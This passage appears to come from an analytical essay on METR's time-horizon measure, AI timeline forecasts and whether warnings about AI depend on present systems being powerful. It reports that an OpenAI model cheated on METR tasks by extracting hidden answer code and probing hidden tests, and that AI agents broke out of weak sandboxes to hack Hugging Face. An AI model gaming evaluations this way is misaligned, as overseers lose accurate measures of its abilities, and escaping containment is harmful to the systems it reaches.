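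Trends can also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the same fifteen doublings would take under three years. The main public model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. According to a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), changing one parameter can move that model's date for the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. The parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and there is little data for choosing its value.

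### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as saying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, given examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing share-trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

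METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and timed their attempts. It rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, or by researchers' estimate if it had no successful time. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, with software that let it use a computer, and an automatic scorer marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

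Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log m)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here m is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When m equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as m increases.

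A twelve-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length describes the tasks as a group, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

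### What METR projected, and what happened

The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend gave mid-2029 as the central estimate for when the horizon would reach 167 hours. They give the early end of the range as mid-2028, and the late end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. They also noted that growth seemed faster from 2024, and that if the faster rate continued, the date would move to around 2027.

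The paper also argued that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI agents would be doing many software tasks that take people days or weeks. Under the formula, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by just under two years, or 3.3 doublings at 207 days each.

Some readers took all this as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study revealed little about such AI and was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The first claim still seems right, but the second is less convincing now because horizons later grew faster than the long-run trend.

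New models roughly followed the trend for a while. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it on-trend. The best model at the time of the original paper had a horizon of about one hour, and doubling every seven months would have brought that to a little over three hours by February 2026. But METR estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is above the old trend, but it is low enough that Lee was unsure whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become worse.

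Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she explains that the result for Opus 4.6 made this guess look too low within weeks, though she didn't take that result's exact figure literally.

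After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) found much faster recent growth but almost exactly the same long-run doubling time. It then added tasks far longer than any in that set and published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main figures: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the earlier results. Going from one hour to forty in the year and a half between the original paper and Astra's release takes about 5.3 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

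The last column of this table uses the same formula to show how capable today's models would have to be, at each of METR's rates, for a person to forecast month-long tasks in two years.

| Models included | Doubling time | Present horizon that a two-year forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days | 14.5 hours |
| 2019 to 2025, enlarged set for recent models | 196 days | 12.6 hours |
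| 2023 to 2025, enlarged set | 131 days | 3.5 hours |
| 2024 to 2025, enlarged set | 89 days | 34 minutes |
| Figure reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1 hour 40 minutes |

All five rates come from the same organisation within two years, yet the present level they require varies by a factor of 25. A forecaster who picks the 89-day figure can assume very little about what current models can do, but she is betting that an unusually fast period will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, attributed the speed-up to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending was a large share of the total. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is a little longer than 89 days, but it comes from different tasks, so it's hard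 to say whether the slowdown has begun.

Other evidence suggests a bend in the opposite direction. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because Anthropic's researchers were using AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the published report, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

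So far, progress on METR's own measure has been faster than the long-run trend in the 2025 projection. If Astra's horizon is about forty hours, a month of work is two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around spring 2027, more than a year before the start of the paper's main range and close to its faster alternative. One of the paper's main authors wrote in METR's January note that what mattered was the slope and the projected date of 2030 for month-long tasks, and thought the paper had done well on both, though that seems generous about the date.

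### How well anyone knows the present level

The models have also become harder to measure. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, an extra term that had made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent figures by up to 20%. METR (2026) then examined other reasonable analysis choices. For Opus 4.6, excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the human completion times lowered it by perhaps 25 to 40%. The particular tasks in the set mattered more than any of these adjustments, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

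Under the formula, with a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut in the present level delays every date by about five or six weeks. A 40% cut delays it by three months. These delays are too short to undermine a warning about 2036 that used the uncorrected figures.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, is much worse. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it slipped code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its horizon, depending on how one treats those attempts:

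| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. By the last estimate, AI could already do month-long tasks in June. By the first, that was almost four doublings away, or about 16 months at a doubling time of four months and 27 at seven. A warning that gave a date of 2028 would be compatible with all three estimates, but a claim that AI capable of month-long tasks was "here" would depend entirely on how one scores cheating.

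METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models, partly because of other test scores and partly because of the long-term trend. The trend gave researchers a reason to judge a present system less capable than one of their own measurements indicated. Critics usually picture forecasters doing the opposite, exaggerating what present systems can do to support a frightening forecast.

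### What the score has to track

All these figures are scores on METR's test, but the warnings are about ability at real work. A trend forecast therefore depends on the metric tracking present systems' real ability at the kind of work the warning concerns, an assumption that people seldom state. Otherwise the trend line starts from a level of ability that no existing system has reached.

The forecast can be useful even if the score does not equal real ability. Suppose that METR's horizon is k times the horizon a model would have on the real work. If k stays the same, real ability doubles as often as the score does and reaches each level log₂(k) doublings later. If k is growing, the forecast also overstates how fast real ability grows. When the score doubles every d months and k doubles every g months, real ability doubles every 1 / (1/d − 1/g) months. For example, if d is 4 and g is 12, real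 ability doubles every 6 months.

Many objections to METR's graph would shift its trend line by a constant amount without changing its slope. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% success threshold. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into the tasks and the technical report but says that METR's publicity went well beyond them. An employee who got half of her assignments wrong would not keep the job for long, and METR agrees that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled just as often, every 204 days. With a doubling time of seven months, requiring 80% would therefore have delayed a forecast by 14 to 18 months.

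The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems to have widened for Opus 4.6. METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. But much of this may come from how the curve was fitted, because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks and those failures flattened the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the 50% horizon was about nine hours and the 80% horizon a little over two, which brings the gap back to a factor of about four. Nobody knows the 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths, and its whole enlarged set had 228.

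How reliable a system must be for a warning to apply also depends on what the warning is about. A system that fails half the time is unusable in a hospital but may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

### Tidy tasks and missing tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no use for judging the large claims people draw from it, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: an automatic scorer marks the answer, no other people or AI systems get in the way, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR had tested whether this affects the trend by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This is fairly good evidence that the gap between the two stays constant,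 but it is limited because even the messy tasks had to have answers that a computer could check.

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth at very different levels, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling. So a person who starts from the software figure when warning about, say, factory robots is implicitly making a false claim about present robots.

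Some kinds of work have no trend to extend yet. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The formula can't start from a success rate of zero, because doubling zero gives zero. A forecaster who expects AI to take over the choice of research directions by 2030 may be right, but she can't derive that date from METR's horizon for software.

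Witkin also complains that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. METR found that on a few of its own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and that AI performance matched what one would expect from the contractors' times. A twelve-hour horizon is therefore closer to twelve hours of a newcomer's work than to twelve hours of an expert's work on her own project, as METR now says prominently. Marcus finds it odd to measure difficulty by human time at all, and METR, in its March post, calls it "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a model finds a task.

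METR also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original set. Since the topics were public, a company could improve its score, perhaps by accident, by training on similar problems. The post also shows how a few failures can distort a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its horizon came out at 59 minutes because failing every task between two and four hours lowered the curve. In its enlarged set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

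METR responds to most of this by saying that people shouldn't rely on any single figure. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee. The case for the long-run slope is stronger, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours and horizons have grown more than 20,000-fold since 2019, so a twofold error at one end barely changes the slope. The recent slope is less certain. METR acknowledged in its January note that if it has systematically misjudged the length of its longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Anyone extrapolating to 2036 needs to know which trajectory we are on, but, in the words of a third LessWrong post's title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

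### A check against real work

Companies have begun to publish internal figures that allow a rough test of whether the score tracks real ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) complete real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

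An agent that succeeds on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of between two and three hours. METR's figure for the best models is about forty hours, so on this evidence k is around 15. Because of this discrepancy, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the graphs are "badly misleading about the current capabilities of AI" and about how fast those capabilities will grow. He doesn't accuse METR of dishonesty, and he says forecasters did their best before real data existed.

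Naam has a good case against anyone who tells the public that AI can now do a week of a researcher's work. But a factor of 15 should not surprise readers of the 2025 paper. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code well, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers would lead us to expect a factor between 5 and 18. A factor of 15 would delay a forecast by about four doublings, or 14 months at METR's latest rate, and a warning about the next decade could still hold after that delay.

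The more serious part of Naam's argument is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. But OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. In March, its agents succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long as the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which they reached 35% by October, so the task length at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are quickly learning to do long tasks some of the time and only slowly learning to do short ones dependably. In that case, Naam's objection is strong against forecasts that AI will replace employees and weaker against warnings about harms that need only an occasional success. Seven months of data from one company can't show which pattern will last.

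### Forecasts that do without a trend

Some people who forecast a date rely on surveys of experts instead of extrapolating a trend, which assumes that the experts' judgement is worth something. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two versions of nearly the same question. The researchers' median date for even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When the question was when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median was 2116. Someone who quotes the earlier date isn't committed to any particular view of ChatGPT, but she should worry that a change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. The experts presumably had some view of current systems in mind when they answered, so her forecast may depend on their impressions of those systems without her knowing what they were.

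Other forecasts extend a trend in something besides ability. In a 2020 report, Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it might take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. The calculation uses the price of computing and the size of research budgets, so it would give much the same date even if every existing language model were useless. It assumes that enough computing power, along with ordinary progress in methods, will produce the ability, not that today's systems have already reached a particular level.

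A forecaster may also be waiting for a breakthrough, like the missing insight in the comparison with the twenty-sided die. Her 40% estimate for the decade assumes nothing about today's systems, but she has to justify the one in twenty chance she gives the breakthrough each year. If the true yearly chance is one in two hundred, the estimate for the decade falls to about 5%, and she can't use benchmarks to determine which chance is right.

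## Do warnings assume that today's systems will develop into dangerous ones?

The claim that today's methods, developed further, will lead to the dangerous systems people warn about is a path claim. A trend line can't establish it, because it shows only how fast language models are improving at a set of tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* includes a reader's objection to comparing AI risk with climate change. The reader says that future climate change is the present kind "but accelerated", whereas nobody can be certain that today's specialised AI leads to superintelligence at all.

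### Weak beginnings and strong dead ends

People easily confuse claims about where a technology leads with claims about what it can do now, but a technology's present ability is a poor guide to where it leads. In October 1928 the airship Graf Zeppelin carried paying passengers across the Atlantic, and no airline offered the crossing by aeroplane until 1939. Someone in 1928 who judged the two technologies by what they could do at the time would have wrongly picked the airship as the one that would eventually carry millions of people over the ocean.

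In 2019, OpenAI worried about releasing its language model GPT-2. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini went to a discussion of the model as Google's representative, intending to argue that the caution was unreasonable. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini says he was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but only because it was "a bumbling incompetent fool". He now thinks the people who worried about what later models could do had the better argument. They could have made that argument while agreeing with him that GPT-2 was incompetent.

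### Present methods in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book refers to present methods. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

Both phrases are about the present, but neither is about what AI systems can do. The claim about techniques is that engineers grow a model instead of designing it. They arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts those numbers over months of training. The claim about understanding is that nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the model will behave. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares called this "the current understanding or lack of understanding".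 According to Kraus, the two of them aren't concerned about any AI system that exists now. These claims amount to saying that the engineers don't know what they have made, so an AI company would be unlikely to advertise them.

Strictly speaking, the thesis doesn't need a path claim either. A hundred-storey tower built of mud brick would fall down, but that doesn't imply that mud brick can reach the hundredth floor. If today's methods can never produce a superintelligence, the thesis could still be true, but nobody would have much reason to care. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need some kind of path claim for their warning to matter.

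Soares and Yudkowsky do not claim to know that today's chatbots will develop into superintelligence. A page of their book's website, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, says of large language models (LLMs) that "it isn't clear". Many readers probably assume a stronger claim, and Soares sounds like he is making one in Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025), where he says, "Chatbots are a stepping stone." He and Yudkowsky say that they wrote the book to warn people about superintelligence, and that they discuss language models because that approach is the one currently working. They are much more confident that the industry will find some route to superintelligence. Kraus lists their reasons: company heads are planning to build it and expect to profit from it, AI systems might automate AI research,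 and nothing in physics rules it out. A person could accept all of these reasons and still think that chatbots will not lead to superintelligence.

The more the eventual method differs from present ones, the less clearly a thesis about "current techniques" covers it. Its proponents can reply that any system counts if its makers produced it by training and can't interpret the result. That seems a fair reading of "anything remotely like", but it excludes systems built after a breakthrough that lets engineers understand what they are building.

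Some related writing goes further than the book. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) opens by saying AI systems now diagnose medical conditions "at expert level". MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction by the institute that Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs, says AI that can do anything a human can seems to be "within reach" because of recent progress. The first is a level claim and the second is close to a path claim. A critic can fairly dispute both, but neither is a premise of the book's thesis.

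### The steps that reviewers found missing

The Argument's book review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals. The second is that waiting for more red flags makes no sense. The reviewer thinks most intelligent disagreement is about the first premise, because many people expect a far better ChatGPT that answers questions and has no goals of its own. She calls current AI "not very smart" and guesses that the labs' present projects will fall short of general superintelligence. She still accepts the claim in the book's title and thinks it is outrageous that companies are trying to build superintelligence.

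A third missing step, the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965, directly affects the path claim. If AI systems can build better ones, today's methods only have to produce a system that can do AI research well enough to find the rest of the way to superintelligence. Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes her complaint that the explosion "gets two sentences in the introduction". If she is right, the omission is serious, because without the explosion a reader needs some other reason to think that methods which produce decent chatbots could produce something smarter than all of humanity.

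Kraus raises the related puzzle of why Soares seems to count a weak system's bad behaviour as evidence about superintelligence but dismiss its good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone, so safety techniques that work on the first kind may fail on the second. Yet Soares cites a chatbot's threats against a New York Times reporter as a sign of what goes wrong when engineers grow AI.

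A bridge that collapses under a cyclist will not hold a lorry, but holding the cyclist doesn't show that it is strong enough for the lorry. Passing a test should still count for more when each load is only slightly heavier than the last, and Kraus suggests that developers could proceed in similarly small steps. Whether they can depends on how suddenly AI systems become dangerous, which nobody can determine by rating this year's models.

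### LeCun's dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, thinks that current systems are weak and on the wrong path. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that we will not get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". In April 2026, he told an audience that "AI sucks", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In September, he told an audience in Paris that language models were very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports.

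LeCun's main argument is that an agent needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action in the present state of the world. For example, a person carrying a full glass can foresee a spill and slow down. Language models learn mostly from text, and LeCun thinks they do well because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but we still have no household robots. His own company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, just as Amodei has in the opposite one.

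The usual reply is that people have announced such limits before and been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares recall the claim that language models think "in a single pass" and can't manage long chains of reasoning. Companies now have the models produce long chains of reasoning, then review and extend them. The growth in METR's time horizons is also hard to reconcile with the idea that language models were about to stall in 2025. LeCun himself, who has a low opinion of language models, makes large exceptions for mathematics and software development. According to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that outside those two fields, current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated.

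Continued progress is good evidence against predictions that it would have stopped by now, but it doesn't rule out a later limit. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini takes seriously the possibility that language models will improve for another year or two and then reach a hard limit, as support vector machines did. Support vector machines were a leading machine learning method in the early 2000s, and their record of success would also have looked encouraging before they reached their limit.

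Readers commenting on a post at Astral Codex Ten discuss one such possible limit. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers can't turn a system that learned by imitating text into one that keeps learning from experience, as a person does in a new job. One reader answers that if scaling stopped producing improvements, AI companies would all look for a new approach at once, and would find it if it exists. The reader may be right, but this prediction rests on the companies' money and talent, and language models' improving test scores don't support it.

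The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. LeCun denies that "just" scaling will work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, but with models that differ from today's and perhaps after "one or two more breakthroughs". If the first such system is a language model with a world model and better memory added, both LeCun and his opponents could claim to have been right.

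Even if LeCun is right about the path to humanlike intelligence, many warnings are about systems that fall short of it. A technology can become quite dangerous even if it never leads to general intelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's explanation that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". But once the containment failed, agents built on language models still broke in.

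LeCun's own project would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares either. AMI Labs would be growing neural networks from data, which is at least remotely like current techniques, so their thesis would apply if the lab ever produced a superintelligence. To answer them, LeCun needs a separate argument that such a system would be safe, and he has begun to make one. In 2025 he said that he wants systems that are controllable "by design", and in Seoul he argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. These arguments concern whether such a system would cause harm, as Hanson's did against Bostrom, and they would need to succeed even if LeCun were right about every limitation of language models.

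### Marcus and mediocre AI

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that AI's promoters and its doomsayers are hard to tell apart, because both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". Gary Marcus is an exception. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, while saying publicly that the existing ones were not much good.

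Marcus explained himself that week in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the near term, he was worried about "Mediocre AI" such as GPT-4, which companies were giving to huge numbers of people and connecting to other software even though it was unreliable. He argued that the harm something can do often depends less on its intelligence than on what it has access to, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

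This warning does require some minimum ability. Nobody would connect a program that produced only gibberish to a bank account, and criminals would have no use for it. But the minimum is low. A reader's comment on Marcus's *The Open Letter Controversy* recalls the Morris worm of 1988, which damaged many computers on the early internet although its code was unremarkable.

His reasons for signing fit the letter less well. In the same post, he defended it because it called only for a pause on a more powerful successor to GPT-4, not a ban on GPT-4 itself. But GPT-4 was his own example of mediocre AI, so the pause would not have reduced the danger he described. If access is what matters, he should have wanted limits on deployment first. He might reply that a pause would have bought time to write such rules, or that companies would deploy the next model just as carelessly. He signed even though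 he agreed that concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" were legitimate.

Two months later he did not sign the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* reports that this was because he found the extinction scenarios "not that concrete". He also wondered why people who believed in them were building the technology.

Gary Marcus's position has changed very little as the models have improved. In December 2025 he was still saying that language models are not AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He had already used the phrase "dress rehearsal" in 2023, and it makes present systems part of a warning without claiming that they will develop into dangerous ones. Marcus argues that if developers can't make a language model obey an instruction not to harm people, we should worry about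 how they would control something more capable, whatever its design. Yudkowsky and Soares also use language models partly in this way, to demonstrate how little anyone understands.

On 9 September 2026, the day Hubinger's post about human extinction spread, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) quoted it as a reason for a boycott, though Marcus added that he doesn't worry much about extinction himself. These positions are consistent, because you can condemn people for doing something they believe is dangerous even if you think it is harmless. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and called the constant attention to such scenarios harmful. By October, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) was reporting Marcus's warning that AI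 would lead to deaths and that the industry could not be left to regulate itself.

### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton's warning came from the opposite judgement of the same models. In March 2023 he told CBS that it was already reasonable to worry about losing control of AI, "even though it's not going to happen in the next year or two". He left Google that spring to speak freely. In May he told MIT Technology Review that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, and now thought "they're very close to it". He told the New York Times that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more.

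One of his reasons was an estimate of what GPT-4 could already do. It had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, but seemed to him to know hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that its method of learning might be better than the brain's. He also pointed out that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and share them immediately, which people can't do. But he told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, the chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people.

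Hinton used GPT-4's apparent knowledge as evidence that today's systems are on a path to dangerous ones, which leaves his warning open to an objection that doesn't apply to Marcus's. If GPT-4 knew less than it appeared to, Hinton would lose part of his case. His argument that copies can share what they learn would not be affected, because it depends on how digital systems work and not on how clever any of them is. Marcus would take a poor result for GPT-4 as support for his own warning.

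The table sorts some people who have warned about AI by how they rated the systems of the time and whether they thought those systems were on the path to AI that matches or surpasses people.

| | On the path | Might be on the path | Not on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems are highly capable | Hinton (May 2023); Amodei (January 2026) | | |
| Current systems are weak or very limited | Astral Codex Ten (September 2025) | The Argument's reviewer (2025) | Marcus (March 2023, December 2025) |

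Amodei belongs in the first cell because, as Kahn reports, he told the Davos audience that AI models would do all software developers' work within a year. The Astral Codex Ten entry refers to its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review describes developers as trusting that AI is still too dumb for its mistakes to matter much, while it quickly gets smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares would go in the middle column, but their thesis doesn't depend on either row.

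Nobody cited here clearly holds that current systems are both highly capable and a dead end. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes close. It calls language models powerful tools that can do "terrible damage" without being autonomous, and it doubts claims that AI may soon act on its own motives, but it doesn't say where the methods lead in the long run. The position is coherent. It is probably rare because people who are impressed by a system tend to take its abilities as a sign of more to come, as Hinton did.

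### Which demands depend on the path

Disagreement about the path to dangerous AI matters most when people ask governments to act. OhmyNews' *'AI 개발 속도를 늦추자' 그 전에 따져봐야 할 것*, a Korean opinion piece on what to ask before agreeing to slow AI down, points out that the proposal could mean at least four things. A government could slow the rate at which models improve, agents gain autonomy, agents are connected to real systems such as payment networks or weapons, or people give agents permission to change files and move money.

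Only a slowdown in improving the models depends on the claim that today's systems will develop into superintelligence, and only if its purpose is to prevent superintelligence. If LeCun is right that language models won't lead there, a limit on training larger ones would give up useful products without preventing superintelligence. It might bring superintelligence closer by pushing money and researchers towards approaches that work better. Someone could still support the limit for another reason, such as that larger models give criminals better hacking advice, but that requires a claim about what somewhat larger models will be able to do.

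Limits on autonomy, connections and permissions make sense even for AI systems that are weak or won't lead to more advanced ones. LeCun's diagnosis of the Hugging Face attack supports stricter rules on containment, and he told his audience at Brown that agents which can't predict the results of their actions "might be dangerous". He and Marcus could support a law setting such limits now. Yudkowsky could too, though he would think it far too little.

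The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is harder to classify. It would shut down all research that could result in superintelligence by any method, so it doesn't assume that language models lead to superintelligence. But it would be enforced by monitoring most of the world's high-performance AI chips, which works only if every route to superintelligence needs many such chips. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that the chip proposals follow from "a very specific set of beliefs", including that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. A reader who accepts that superintelligence would be deadly could reject those beliefs and favor a very different policy.

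A demand that relies on the path doesn't require certainty about it either. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in five chance that language models lead to superintelligence, and a one in two chance that this would end in catastrophe. The risk by that route is 10%. To bring it below 1% without changing the second figure, LeCun would have to persuade the government that the first is below one in fifty. His evidence about household robots doesn't seem nearly strong enough for that. But Newport notes that arguments from expected value can justify spending heavily to prevent exceedingly rare events, and Elon Musk uses the same logic to argue for settling other planets. The weaker the evidence for the path, the more the cost of the measure should count, and a training cap is far more expensive than a well-built sandbox.

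Research on understanding and controlling language models is one of the least controversial proposals, but much of its long-term value depends on today's systems developing into the dangerous ones, which may instead have a different design. A ban on building superintelligence by any method doesn't depend on this, so in this respect the more extreme proposal assumes less about today's AI than the research proposal does.

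## Which public warnings say outright that current systems are powerful?

Between 2023 and 2026, Yoshua Bengio put his name to four public warnings: an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a one-sentence statement about extinction, a demand for a ban on superintelligence, and a long paper about AI systems that do AI research. All four warn about systems that nobody had built yet, but only the open letter and the paper also claim outright that existing systems were already powerful. We therefore can't infer much about a warning's claims about present systems from who signed it.

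### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The letter is dated eight days after GPT-4's release and had 27,565 signatures by early May.

| Words in the letter | Kind of claim | Does it need GPT-4 to be impressive? |
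|---|---|---|
| "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | Level claim | Yes |
| "Having succeeded in creating powerful AI systems" | Level claim | Yes |
| "ever more powerful digital minds" | Rate claim, with a level claim in the word "minds" | Only for "minds" |
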